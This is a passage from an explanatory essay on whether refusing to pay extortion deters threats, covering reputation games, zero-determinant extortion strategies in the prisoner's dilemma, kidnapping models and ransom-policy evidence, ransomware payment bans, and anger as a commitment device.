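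The analysis changes if the same adversary keeps coming back and each side is unsure of the other's motives. The adversary may want a reputation for carrying out threats, and the philosopher David Gauthier has defended such policies. In Kreps and Wilson's version, the two sides play a long game of Chicken. In each round, an ordinary player has a small chance of giving in, and otherwise holds out despite the harm to itself. Whichever player gives in first keeps losing for the rest of the game. Adversaries who appear only once have much less reason to fight for a reputation, so a victim's record of refusing should work better against a series of strangers than against one persistent gang.

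### The chain store in the laboratory

In *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994) had people play a version of the chain-store game. One player acted as a monopolist who faced a different potential entrant in each of eight periods. "Weak" monopolists did better in any single period by accepting entry, while "strong" ones did better by fighting. Weak monopolists often fought all entrants in the early periods, contrary to the backward induction argument.

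They did so even when the experimenters had not included any strong monopolists. Kreps and Wilson's theory could explain this if the players suspected one another of being naturally stubborn. However, the experiment contradicted several specific predictions of the theory and of more general models of the same kind. The players built reputations, but their choices did not follow the carefully balanced probabilities of the worked example.

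Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) argue that the experiment gave players so few options that we can learn little from it about real markets. *Hunting Unicorns* (Edlin, Roux and colleagues, 2019) reports different experiments, in which the threat of price cuts after entry did discourage entrants and let incumbents charge monopoly prices. The reduced prices stayed above cost, so carrying out the threat may have hurt the incumbent less than a price war hurts Selten's chain.

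### Extortion in a repeated prisoner's dilemma

Repeated games also allow a kind of extortion without an announced threat. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting is better in a single round whatever the other player does, but players who meet repeatedly can reward cooperation and punish defection.

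In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) discovered strategies that let one player claim an unfair share of the gains. The extortioner cooperates with a probability that depends only on the outcome of the previous round. Each player's gain is their average payoff minus 1, the payoff when both defect. The following strategy has an extortion factor of 3, meaning that the extortioner's gain is three times the victim's.

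| Previous round | Extortioner's gain | Victim's gain | Extortioner's gain minus 3 × victim's | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1/2 |
| Only the victim cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is 1 if the extortioner has just cooperated, or 0 if it has just defected, plus 1/26 of the number in the fourth column. That added amount is the change in the extortioner's chance of cooperating from one round to the next. A probability must stay between 0 and 1, so these changes must average zero over a long game. The fourth column must then average zero too, which means that the extortioner's average gain is three times the victim's, whatever the victim does.

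Against a victim who always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates on average in 7 rounds out of 11 and defects in the other 4. Its average payoff is (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11, or about 3.73, and the victim's is 7 × 3/11, or about 1.91. Mutual cooperation would give each of them 3.

A victim that only adapts, by trying small changes and keeping those that raise its payoff, will still move towards full cooperation. If it always defects, both players get 1. If it cooperates at random half the time, it gets about 1.52 and the extortioner gets 2.56. Each increase in cooperation raises the victim's payoff, which reaches 1.91 at full cooperation. Akin (2012), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, also notes that always cooperating is the best reply to a fixed extortion strategy.

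An extortioner has no reason to choose an extortion factor of 3 if it knows that the victim will refuse any unequal terms. A victim who defects in every round gets 0.91 less per round than one who gives in, but the extortioner gets 2.73 less. That leaves the extortioner with only 1 per round, when it could get 3 by agreeing to cooperate fairly. Press and Dyson say that only a player with a theory of mind about the opponent can do better than give in. The repeated game then becomes an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing.

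The victim's refusal works only if the extortioner can still change its strategy. If the extortioner never will, the victim just loses 0.91 a round by refusing. The advantage goes to the player the other side believes will not adapt, as it does to the player who commits first in the extortion game. A victim may also be able to leave. *A Predictive Strategy for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2020) points out that these strategies cannot control matches from which the extortioner is absent.

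Extortioners also do badly against each other, since both end up defecting and get 1 each. This is one reason extortion tends not to last in models where successful strategies spread through a population. Adami and Hintze found that extortionate strategies evolve into less coercive ones (*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, 2012). Stewart and Plotkin found that generous strategies do better (*From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies*, 2013).

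### Do people give in?

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested extortion on 60 first-year biology students in Germany. Each student played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, with payoffs of €0.50, €0.30, €0.10 and nothing. The students did not know that their opponent was a program, or how many rounds they would play. Two programs were extortionate, with factors of 3 and 1.5. The other two were generous, meaning that they rewarded cooperation but were not designed to earn more than the student. All four gave the students a financial reason to cooperate in every round.

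The extortionate programs beat their human opponents but earned less than the generous ones.

| Program | Program's average earnings per round |
|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | €0.192 |
| Mildly extortionate | €0.208 |
| Mildly generous | €0.235 |
| Strongly generous | €0.237 |

The strongly extortionate program used a factor of 3, with the worked example's payoffs in tenths of a euro. Against students who always cooperated, it would have earned about €0.37 a round in a long game, so it got only about half of what it could have extorted.

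Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against the extortionate programs and 67.7% against the generous ones. Against generous programs, cooperation rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. Against extortionate programs, it rose only from 30.3% to 39.7%, which could have been chance. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students playing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those playing generous ones.

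When a student cooperated 10% less against the strongly extortionate program, the student lost about €0.011 a round and the program lost about €0.029. Hilbe and colleagues treat such refusals as costly punishment. The students learned to cooperate with the generous programs, which were just as complicated. This is evidence against another explanation the paper considers, that the students had too little time to learn that cooperation paid. More than half of the participants said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

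The refusals could not have improved the offer, because the program never changed its strategy. Since the students did not know this, some may have hoped to change their opponent's behavior, while others may just have disliked being exploited. Either motive would make a person a poor target for extortion. An extortioner who cared only about money and could choose between the four programs would have chosen a generous one.

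Later experiments show that this result depends on the circumstances. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) found the opposite ranking. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016) gave some players more power than others. In the version where players could be replaced, powerful players who extorted earned 27.1 cents a round, compared with 22.1 for those who did not. The extorters' partners earned 16.1 cents instead of 22.1.

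People may also keep extorting when it is not profitable in the game itself. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019), people played both the extortioners and the victims. Victims often responded to extortion by defecting, even though this reduced their own earnings. Without a €10 bonus for winning, extortioners earned less than generous players. With the bonus, extortion was profitable, and the victims' resistance did not make the extortioners more cooperative. An adversary with an outside reward for winning can ignore a victim's refusals and still profit.

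D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try to extort one another. They succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation collapse.

### Last encounters, large stakes and hidden records

A reputation is worth protecting only if there will be later encounters. In Kreps and Wilson's model, deterrence weakens near the last encounter, and in the example with two adversaries, the second makes its threat. The problem is worse in a prisoner's dilemma between rational players who know the number of rounds. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* notes that the only equilibrium is then to defect in every round. An adversary may therefore do best to approach a firm that is about to close, or an official in her last week.

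If nobody knows which encounter will be the last, the victim's choice depends on how much it cares about the future. Kreps and Wilson's analysis implies that, in the extortion game, an ordinary victim pays the first adversary that threatens if each encounter matters to the victim less than 0.4 times as much as the one before. At 0.4, the later payments that a refusal could save are worth 6 × (0.4 + 0.4² + ...) = 4, which equals the extra cost of refusing now.

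Large stakes make refusing harder to justify. If the harm were 100 instead of 10 and the demand were still 6, refusing would cost an extra 94, and the victim would have to avoid 16 later payments to make up for it. A victim who would be killed or bankrupted by the harm would have no later encounters in which to benefit. Refusals when the stakes were small also may not convince the adversary that the victim will refuse when they are large. A shopkeeper who has refused ten demands backed by threats to break his windows has not shown what he would do if someone threatened his daughter.

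Finally, later adversaries have to learn what the victim did. In the example with two adversaries, refusing is worthwhile only if it stops the second at least two-thirds of the time, so an ordinary victim pays the first if the second has less than a two-thirds chance of hearing about the refusal. The first adversary then has only a 40% chance of meeting a refusal, so it is no longer deterred and makes the threat. Victims can publicise their refusals, but those who paid also have a reason to claim they refused, so adversaries need a way to check. A blackmail victim may be unable to prove it refused without revealing the secret it wants to protect.

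## Does a declared refusal to pay deter kidnappers and ransomware gangs?

The US and British governments say publicly that they will not make concessions to terrorists who take hostages. They announce this before any particular kidnapping, so it is an attempt at precommitment. Kidnappers have since taken hundreds of hostages from these countries and from others said to pay, so researchers can try to test whether refusing works.

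### Selten's model of kidnapping

Selten's *A simple game model of kidnapping* (1976) treats the crime as a game between a kidnapper and the hostage's family. *Kidnapping model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017) sets out that game in full and extends it.

1. The kidnapper decides whether to take a hostage. If he doesn't, both sides get 0.
2. He demands a ransom *D*.
3. The family offers an amount *C*, which can be anything from nothing to *D*.
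4. The kidnapper either kills the hostage, or takes the offer and releases the hostage.
5. The police catch him with probability *q*, whichever he did. If they catch him after a release, the family gets its money back.

Killing the hostage never benefits the kidnapper, because he gives up the ransom and his punishment if caught is at least as severe as if he had released the hostage. By backward induction, a fully rational kidnapper would release the hostage even for nothing, so the family would have no reason to pay. Selten therefore assumed that the kidnapper might kill against his own interest if he thought the offer too low. The probability of this is *a*(1 − *C*/*D*), where *C* is the offer, *D* is the demand and *a* is a number between 0 and 1. It equals *a* if the family offers nothing, and falls steadily to zero as the offer approaches the demand.

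The family loses *W* if the hostage dies, so it weighs the cost of a higher offer against the lower risk of death. Its best choice is to pay in full whenever the demand is no more than

*a*/(1 + *a*) × *W*/(1 − *q*).

If the family would give $900,000 to avoid the death, *a* is 1/2 and *q* is 1/4, then the limit is $400,000. If the kidnapper demands $800,000, the family does best to offer only $200,000, and he has a 37.5% chance of killing the hostage. If he demands more than $1.2 million, the family does best to offer nothing. He therefore demands $400,000, the family pays it, and the hostage goes free.

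The kidnapper in this example never kills anyone, but he can collect a ransom only because he might. If *a* were 0.1, the most he could get would be about $109,000. He doesn't need a binding device as long as the family believes he might act against his own interest.

Better policing raises ransoms but can still deter kidnappers. If the police catch half of all kidnappers instead of a quarter, the ransom rises to $600,000, because the family is more likely to get its money back. The kidnapper keeps $300,000 on average in both cases, but he is punished twice as often. If the punishment is as bad for him as losing $800,000, his expected profit falls from $100,000 to a loss of $100,000, and he gives up kidnapping.

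Iqbal and colleagues let the chance of capture depend on whether the kidnapper kills or releases the hostage. He still does best to release the hostage if the police are more likely to catch him after a killing. But killing may become the rational choice if a release makes capture more likely, perhaps because the hostage can describe him.

As in the extortion game, a family that cannot pay is safe only if the kidnapper knows it. If he doesn't, he takes the hostage anyway, and in the example the hostage dies half the time.

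### Why governments are tempted to pay

A government that announces that it will not pay ransoms faces the problem of time inconsistency, which the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed in 1977. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best plan now but will no longer be the best choice when it has to be carried out. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it would do well to declare that it will never pay for flood defences there. But once people have built houses, protecting them is better than letting them flood, and people who foresee this will build.

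In the extortion game, if a victim has announced that it won't pay but is threatened anyway by an adversary committed to carrying out the threat, the announcement has failed and the victim still loses less by paying. A government in this position has no reason to refuse except the effect on later kidnappers, unless it has also arranged a penalty for paying or given the decision to someone who cannot pay. It has to weigh that effect against the life of a hostage whose family is on television.

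The American government has given in to this temptation. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, reviewed the history for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. In 1970 the Tupamaros, a guerrilla group in Uruguay, kidnapped the American official Dan Mitrione. The government considered paying a ransom disguised as a reward for information, but the guerrillas killed him after ten days. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to get its help in freeing American hostages in Lebanon. The captors released some hostages but kidnapped others, which gave them more hostages to trade.

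The American policy of refusal dates from March 1973, when the Palestinian group Black September was holding two American diplomats in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. When reporters asked President Nixon about this, he said the United States would not give in to blackmail. The terrorists heard the broadcast, and hours later they murdered both diplomats and a Belgian official. Because Nixon announced his refusal after the diplomats had been taken, it could protect only future diplomats.

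### How many victims have to refuse?

A bound adversary in the extortion game gains from a threat only if the chance that the victim refuses is below 5/8. If the adversary cannot tell which victims will refuse, that chance is the share of victims who would refuse. The table below shows the results for 100 possible victims.

| Victims who would refuse | Adversary's total from threatening everyone | Victims' total loss |
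|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 600 |
| 40 | 180 | 760 |
| 62 | 4 | 848 |
| 63 | −4, so it makes no threats | 0 |

Below the threshold, refusing makes the victims as a group worse off, because each refuser loses 10 instead of 6 and the threats continue. The refusal that reaches the threshold ends the threats and protects everyone, including the 37 who would have paid. A self-interested victim would like 63 others to refuse so that it never has to. This gives governments a reason to impose a rule on a group of victims instead of letting each decide.

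If adversaries can tell in advance who will refuse to pay, they leave those people alone and threaten the ones who will pay. Refusal then protects the refuser but may direct more threats at everyone else. Whether a national policy of refusal protects that nation's citizens therefore depends on whether kidnappers choose victims by nationality. If they take any foreigner they can find, one country's refusal makes all foreigners slightly less valuable as hostages, while its own citizens suffer the consequences of refusal.

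Even when refusing to pay deters kidnappers, it protects potential future victims at the current hostage's expense, since that hostage gains nothing from kidnappings prevented later. Officials have less personally at stake than the hostage's family, so they can refuse more easily, which helps deterrence but makes the hostage's situation worse.

The figure of 5/8 comes from the payoffs chosen for the example. In general, if the adversary gains *G* from a payment and loses *L* after a refusal, a threat is profitable when the share of refusers is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). A kidnapper who gains something from a refusal, such as publicity, has a smaller *L* and is harder to deter. If the publicity is worth more to him than the trouble of the kidnapping, no number of refusals will deter him.

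### Do concessions lead to more kidnappings?

The best evidence that a declared refusal to pay is a deterrent comes from two statistical studies. *Hostage taking* (Brandt and Sandler, 2009) tracked kidnappings, skyjackings and other hostage incidents over time and tested whether each type responded to earlier concessions, deaths and violent endings. Past concessions had the strongest effect on later kidnappings.

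In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) compared three groups of countries: the United States and Britain; the European Union without Britain; and ten countries that reportedly pay, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain. They modelled the number of kidnappings, allowing the underlying rate to change at certain dates. Jenkins gives the share of cases in which the kidnappers obtained a concession.

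| Nationality of hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| Britain | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Brandt and colleagues estimated that kidnappers' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group, and 26% to 57% more in 1978–2013. For the United States and Britain, the 87% is an increase that the model implies they avoided by refusing, so nobody could have observed it.

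In the table, kidnappers obtained a recorded concession in less than a quarter of cases, even among the countries that reportedly pay. If a threshold like 5/8 applied to kidnappers and the records were complete, kidnapping these countries' citizens for ransom would not be worthwhile. Either kidnappers lose much less from a refusal than the adversary in the extortion game does, or they want something other than ransom, or governments are hiding payments. Hidden payments are certainly part of the answer. The essay *Four Myths About Ransoms* cites a 2014 New York Times investigation, which found that European governments that officially denied paying had helped al-Qaeda and its affiliates take in at least $125 million from kidnapping.

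Cause and effect are also hard to separate. A group that captures territory can hold hostages for longer, which may help it win concessions and kidnap more people. Concessions and kidnappings would then rise together even if neither caused the other.

A third group of researchers got different results from the same data source at different times. In *Negotiating with terrorists*, Arin, Feess and Reich (2011) combined the numbers of incidents, hostages and deaths in 125 countries into an index of terrorism. The index rose by about 0.72% for a 1% increase in the rate of negotiation, and by about 0.37% for a 1% increase in the rate of successful negotiation. On these figures, negotiating without conceding anything was even worse than conceding. In monthly data for single countries, more negotiation was followed by more terrorism in Iraq and Lebanon but less in Colombia.

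The published version, by Arin, Feess and colleagues (2019), used 1,435 hostage incidents from 1978 to 2005 and a more flexible model. It found that moderate rates of successful negotiation increased later terrorism but higher rates tended to reduce it, with the turning point at about 20%. This result doesn't fit the claim that more concessions always bring more attacks. But because the conclusion changed so much with the statistical method, neither version should count for much against the studies by Brandt and his co-authors.

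The case histories that Jenkins collected give mixed evidence on whether refusing concessions deters kidnappers. Brazil released 15 prisoners in 1969 in exchange for the American ambassador. Kidnappers then obtained 40 prisoners for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one, which suggests that concessions encouraged larger demands. But kidnappings also continued in Uruguay, which refused to release any prisoners. By the mid-1970s kidnappings had declined in both countries and in Argentina, whatever the governments' policies on paying. Jenkins attributes the decline mainly to the suppression of the groups responsible. Some of the methods were brutal, and he does not endorse them. In the United States, where families routinely pay ransoms to ordinary criminals, kidnapping is rare because the police usually catch the kidnappers. This fits Selten's model, in which a high enough chance of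 punishment makes kidnapping unprofitable even when every family pays.

### Who gets kidnapped, and who comes home?

*To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), a report by the think tank New America, concludes that there is no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens are kidnapped. It covers 1,185 Western hostages taken by terrorists, militants and pirates between 2001 and 2016. The United States, which refuses to pay ransoms, had the most hostages, with 225, followed by Italy with 148, France with 143 and Britain, which also refuses, with 137.

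These counts are not adjusted for population. The United States has about five times as many people as France but had only 1.6 times as many hostages. Even that comparison is of limited use, because it doesn't account for how many people of each nationality were working or travelling in places like Iraq, Syria and Yemen. Sandler, who co-wrote the 2016 statistical study, thinks Americans will be the main target whatever they do, because kidnapping them brings publicity. He argues in *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (2016), a university press release, that many more Americans would have been taken if their government had paid. The release counts 84 American victims since 2001, well under half of New America's figure, so the totals depend on which incidents a researcher includes.

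Jenkins gives several reasons why the policy might not deter kidnappers. Of 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016 in one database, remote tribal groups or lone individuals carried out 18, and they are unlikely to have understood American policy. Unknown perpetrators, apparently mostly criminal gangs after cash, carried out another 118. Such a gang does not care whether the government will pay if the hostage's family or employer will. Other kidnappers know the policy but do not believe it. When Qatar negotiated the release of the American journalist Peter Theo Curtis in Syria in 2014, everyone involved denied paying, but the public speculated that there had been a deal.

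Kidnappers may also take whoever is available. Loertscher and Milton's *Held Hostage* (2015), a West Point study that Jenkins discusses, found little sign that jihadist groups choose victims by nationality. France, which the media often accuse of paying, had no discernible rise in kidnappings. These findings conflict with those of Brandt and colleagues, and Jenkins thinks only more detailed research can settle the matter. Location complicates the question, because al-Qaeda's kidnappers in North Africa worked in former French territory, where continental Europeans were easier to find.

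The effect on people already in captivity is much clearer. New America found that jihadist groups freed 81% of hostages from the European Union (excluding Britain), but 33% of Britons and 25% of Americans. In Syria, the Islamic State released 14 of its 16 continental European hostages, but all four of its American hostages died. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist groups murdered 47% of their American hostages, compared with 12% of other Westerners.

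Refusal to pay is probably not the whole explanation, because these groups were at war with the United States and had other reasons to kill Americans. They also killed 32% of their British hostages. Other kinds of groups murdered only 6% of theirs, and Jenkins notes that some of those groups wanted cash and got it from private parties. France is a useful comparison because jihadists are similarly hostile to it yet release far more of its citizens.

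France also tried to become tougher in 2010, by paying fewer ransoms and attempting more rescues. Twelve of the 16 French deaths in New America's database came after that change, but at least some of them resulted from the rescues. France also continued to pay in some cases, so this is a poor test of a strict refusal.

Refusing therefore does large and fairly well-documented harm to hostages, while its benefit to others is plausible but uncertain. Jenkins does not conclude that the United States should start paying. Ransoms finance further attacks, and releasing prisoners undermines the courts, so a government could have good reasons to refuse even if refusal deterred nobody. He also thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusals prevent it. Concessions could encourage kidnapping without refusals preventing it if kidnappers learn from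 payments that the method works but seldom hear about, or believe, refusals.

### Stopping the families from paying

When a government refuses to pay ransoms, relatives and employers can still pay. In Argentina in the 1970s, the government refused but companies paid, so guerrillas moved from kidnapping officials to kidnapping executives. Their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. A single kidnapping could bring in as much as the Tupamaros in Uruguay made from about 30 bank robberies. The government's refusal may have protected officials by shifting the danger to executives, whose employers would pay.

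In a 2011 draft, Arin and colleagues examined whether terrorists who cannot profit from hostages turn to bombings or armed attacks instead. They found no evidence of this, or that one country's willingness to negotiate affected terrorism in other countries. However, their data covered only international terrorism, and most kidnapping is domestic crime.

Some countries have tried to make refusal binding by law. Under a 1991 Italian law, the authorities freeze the assets of a kidnapped person's family. In Selten's model, this should work better than announcing a refusal, because it removes the money that the kidnapper hopes to get. It also spares the family from having to refuse payment for the sake of strangers, which it would find almost impossible. But a family with rich friends or money abroad can still pay, and it now has a reason to hide the kidnapping from the police.

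Jenkins writes that Italy and Colombia outlawed ransom payments for a time with little apparent effect. This is a judgement about the trend, since nobody knows how many kidnappings there would have been without the laws. He expects bans to drive negotiations underground, and doubts that prosecutors would want to charge people for trying to save their relatives. The United States has never had such a ban, and in 2015 President Obama confirmed that the government would not prosecute families who paid.

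### Ransomware

Ransomware gangs break into an organisation's computers, encrypt its files and demand money for the key. Many also steal data and threaten to publish it. The victims are often companies or public bodies, and a ban on paying is easier to enforce against them than against a kidnap victim's desperate family.

In other ways, these gangs are harder to deter than kidnappers. They do much of the harm before making the demand, and they can carry out the rest of the threat by withholding the decryption key, so they don't need to bind themselves to punish a refusal. Suppose a gang gains 5 from a payment, as in the extortion game, but loses only 0.25 on a failed attack. Attacks are then profitable until more than 95% of victims refuse, compared with 62.5% in that game.

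Figures from Coveware, a company that negotiates with attackers on behalf of victims, are consistent with this. It reported that about 85% of the victims it dealt with paid at the start of 2019, but only about 25% at the end of 2024. Gangs kept attacking even though the share of refusals had passed 5/8. However, Coveware's clients are not a random sample, and its figures leave out companies that pay without hiring a negotiator.

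Governments have mostly started by restricting ransomware payments by their own institutions. In 2021 North Carolina barred state and local public bodies from paying attackers or communicating with them. Florida banned such payments in 2022. In 2023 dozens of governments in the International Counter Ransomware Initiative declared that institutions under their national authority should not pay, but the declaration has no legal force. In July 2025 the British government said it would go ahead with a ban covering public bodies and the operators of critical national infrastructure.

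These rules make a refusal more believable than a speech does, because an official who pays would break the law. Whether the rules deter attacks depends on how gangs find their victims. A gang that picks a hospital deliberately can look up the law and choose a private company instead, as the guerrillas in Argentina did. A gang that attacks any computer with a known weakness may not learn who the victim is until it has broken in. One state's public bodies are also a tiny share of that gang's potential victims, so their refusals hardly affect its profits. They would suffer the consequences of refusing while the threats continued.

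A gang that has stolen a hospital's patient records may also sell them to other criminals if the hospital cannot pay, so it can make money even when it receives no ransom. This makes *L* smaller still. If the sale covers the cost of the attack, a ban on ransoms can reduce the gang's profit but cannot remove it.

Good backups help with encrypted files but not stolen ones. An organisation that can restore its systems for less than the ransom would rather refuse to pay even after the attack, so its refusal is time-consistent and needs no law to enforce it.

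## Can anger, pride or apparent madness serve as a commitment?

A shopkeeper with no time lock and no later threats to deter may still refuse to pay an extortioner because the demand makes him furious. In the 1980s the economists Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank argued that such a temper can be useful. An angry person will carry out a threat or refusal even when it harms him and a calm person would back down, so other people have a reason to believe him. Guilt can make a promise believable in the same way.

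Hirshleifer's *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987) distinguishes anger and gratitude, which respond to what someone has done, from lasting love or hatred. Anger supports a threat better than hatred does, because a threat works only if the harm depends on the target's refusal.

Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, modelled which tastes would emerge if tastes had to help people commit to actions that later look unattractive. His example is blushing. A blush embarrasses a liar, but other people trust someone more readily if they know he blushes when he lies. Frank's book *Passions Within Reason* followed in 1988. In this theory, anger makes people punish a cheat however much they lose by it, as Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*.

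### How much anger is enough?

Suppose the victim in the extortion game feels an extra loss *d* from paying, out of anger or wounded pride. Like a forfeit for paying, this loss makes the victim refuse when *d* is above 4, and an adversary that can see it makes no threat. The victim's material payoff, which excludes feelings, is then 0 instead of −6, and the victim doesn't suffer the anger because no threat provokes it.

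If adversaries cannot see the anger, they make the threat and the victim loses 10. But a temper, like a binding device, can often fail to deter threats and still be worthwhile. If known payers always receive threats, an angry victim does better on average than a payer as long as more than 40% of adversaries notice the anger.

Weaker feelings matter when the victim isn't sure the adversary will carry out the threat. A victim with a *d* of 2 pays only if the chance of harm is above 0.8 instead of 0.6, and so calls more bluffs.

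The adversary may also be able to change its demand. A victim with a *d* of 5 refuses to pay 6 but would pay anything less than 5. If the adversary receives whatever the victim pays, and a threat costs it 1, it can demand slightly less than 5 and still make almost 4. Moderate pride therefore reduces what the victim pays, but only extreme pride, with a *d* above 9, makes every demand unprofitable.

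*Emotions as strategic signals* argues that Frank's game theory relies on David Gauthier's idea of constrained maximisation, and that other critics have already refuted this idea. On Gauthier's view, a rational person can stick to a cooperative policy even when breaking it would pay. The extortion example doesn't depend on that view, because refusing is the better option for a victim with a *d* above 4 once feelings are counted.

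### Would a taste for refusing spread?

People don't usually choose their tempers. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed the indirect evolutionary approach to study where the preferences behind them might come from. In this approach, each person inherits some preferences and acts on them. The preferences then spread or die out according to the material payoffs they produce, such as food or money, whether or not the person cares about those payoffs.

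In the extortion game, if adversaries can see who is angry, angry victims get 0 and calm ones get −6. Anger therefore spreads, even though an angry victim would choose the materially worse option if threatened.

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007) how much this depends on whether people can observe one another's preferences. If they cannot, a stable population must behave as in a Nash equilibrium of the material game, because unusual preferences cannot influence anyone else and can only lead the person who has them to make materially worse choices. If they can, some equilibria that waste resources stop being stable, because newcomers can recognise one another and do better.

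The theorems cover games in which both players have the same role, so they don't apply to the extortion game, which is only an illustration. That game also has two Nash equilibria when adversaries can bind themselves. In one, adversaries threaten and victims pay, and in the other, victims would refuse and adversaries make no threats. The second could persist for a while even if nobody could see anyone's temper, because victims lose nothing by being disposed to refuse when nobody threatens them.

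Occasional mistakes would undermine anger as a commitment. Suppose one victim in 20 is threatened anyway, by an adversary bound to carry out the threat. Refusers then lose 0.5 on average and payers lose 0.3, so payers gradually spread. Once payers exceed 3/8 of the population, threatening everyone becomes profitable. Refusers then lose 10 each and payers lose 6, so anger dies out.

The effect of preferences is less clear when people can see them only imperfectly. Dekel and colleagues found that even a rare signal can destabilise some equilibria if it reveals the other person's preferences completely. *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (Pardo, 2017) showed that if the signal is almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium, in which each player would lose by switching, is stable however often the signal appears. Signs of someone's temper therefore have to be fairly informative to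 make much difference.

### Why doesn't everyone fake it?

A calm victim who looks furious gets the same protection as an angry one and can still give in if a threat comes. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) accept in *The Evolution of Morality and the Role of Commitment* that this is a serious problem. Once committed people are common, a mutant who only seems committed has an advantage whenever there is some noise.

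In the extortion game, adversaries leave angry-looking victims alone as long as more than 5/8 of those victims really would refuse to pay. If more than 3/8 are faking, adversaries start threatening everyone who looks angry. The fakers then pay and lose 6, while the really angry victims refuse and lose 10.

Frank replied that the signals are hard or burdensome to fake. Few people can blush at will, and some facial muscles are difficult to move deliberately. He also expected honest people and fakers to coexist. When almost everyone is honest, checking isn't worth the trouble, so fakers do well. As they multiply, people start to check and the fakers lose their advantage.

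Real anger can survive even if the penalty for faking it is small. Suppose again that one angry-looking victim in 20 receives a threat by mistake. A really angry victim loses 0.5 on average, and a faker loses 0.3 plus the penalty for faking, so real anger does better when that penalty is above 0.2. However, a calm victim who can't become angry loses 6 without faking, and would therefore gain by faking unless the penalty were at least 5.7. A small penalty can be enough for selection to favor an angry temperament over many generations, but it won't stop calm people from pretending to be angry.

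### Do people refuse bad offers?

The main evidence that people have such tempers comes from experiments with the ultimatum game. A responder who wanted only money would accept any positive offer, but many responders reject low ones.

In *Predictably Angry* (2014), van Leeuwen, Noussair and colleagues ran the game with 262 participants at Tilburg University. Each proposer had €9 and could offer the responder either €2 or €5 and keep the rest. Of the 131 proposers, 69 offered €2, and 20 of the 69 responders rejected it. All 62 responders who were offered €5 accepted.

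The threat of rejection was not strong enough to deter a proposer who cared only about money. Responders accepted the low offer in 49 of 69 cases, earning the proposer €7 each time. The low offer therefore earned about €4.97 on average, compared with €4 for the high offer. More than 3/7 of responders would have had to reject the low offer to make it less profitable than the high one. Those who did reject it gave up €2 each.

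Experienced negotiators seem no calmer than other people. LeVeck and colleagues (2014), whose abstract Lewis (2015) reposted in *No deal*, point out that models of international bargaining assume policy makers will not reject offers when doing so is against their own interests. In their study, 102 policy and business elites played the ultimatum game and were more likely to reject low offers than undergraduates or the general public were.

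People may reject unfair offers to punish the proposer, but in an experiment by Yamagishi and colleagues (2009), cited by van Leeuwen and colleagues, many people rejected low offers even though this reduced only their own payoff. Yamagishi and colleagues attributed this to anger. If they are right, anger can make people refuse even when refusing achieves nothing, as it would have to do to guarantee a refusal.

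Frank's theory fits these results, but so do others. One is that people evolved a habit of refusing because they usually met the same partners again. Akdeniz and van Veelen doubt this, because people in experiments adjust their behaviour quite accurately to the chance of meeting again. Another is that refusing very small offers loses people so little that selection barely removes the habit. Akdeniz and van Veelen object that, in the genetic version of this model, offers reach realistic levels only with implausibly high mutation rates or with selection so weak that the model predicts nothing. Responders also don't seem to refuse out of confusion, since they know they are losing money and accept the loss to get even.

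They also note that chimpanzees behave differently from humans in the ultimatum game, although their groups are similarly related. They suggest that humans faced more situations in which planning and working together gave others a chance to exploit them. This is a reasonable argument for taking commitment seriously, but the fact that people have a taste for refusing does not show that it evolved because it deterred anyone.

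### Can other people see it coming?

To test this directly, Van Leeuwen and colleagues photographed the responders with neutral expressions before telling them about the game, and also filmed them reading a text about printer cartridges or acting out emotions. They then showed 304 observers in Amsterdam 20 pairs of responders who had received the low offer. In each pair, one had accepted it and the other had rejected it. The observers could earn €5 for each correct choice in four randomly drawn trials.

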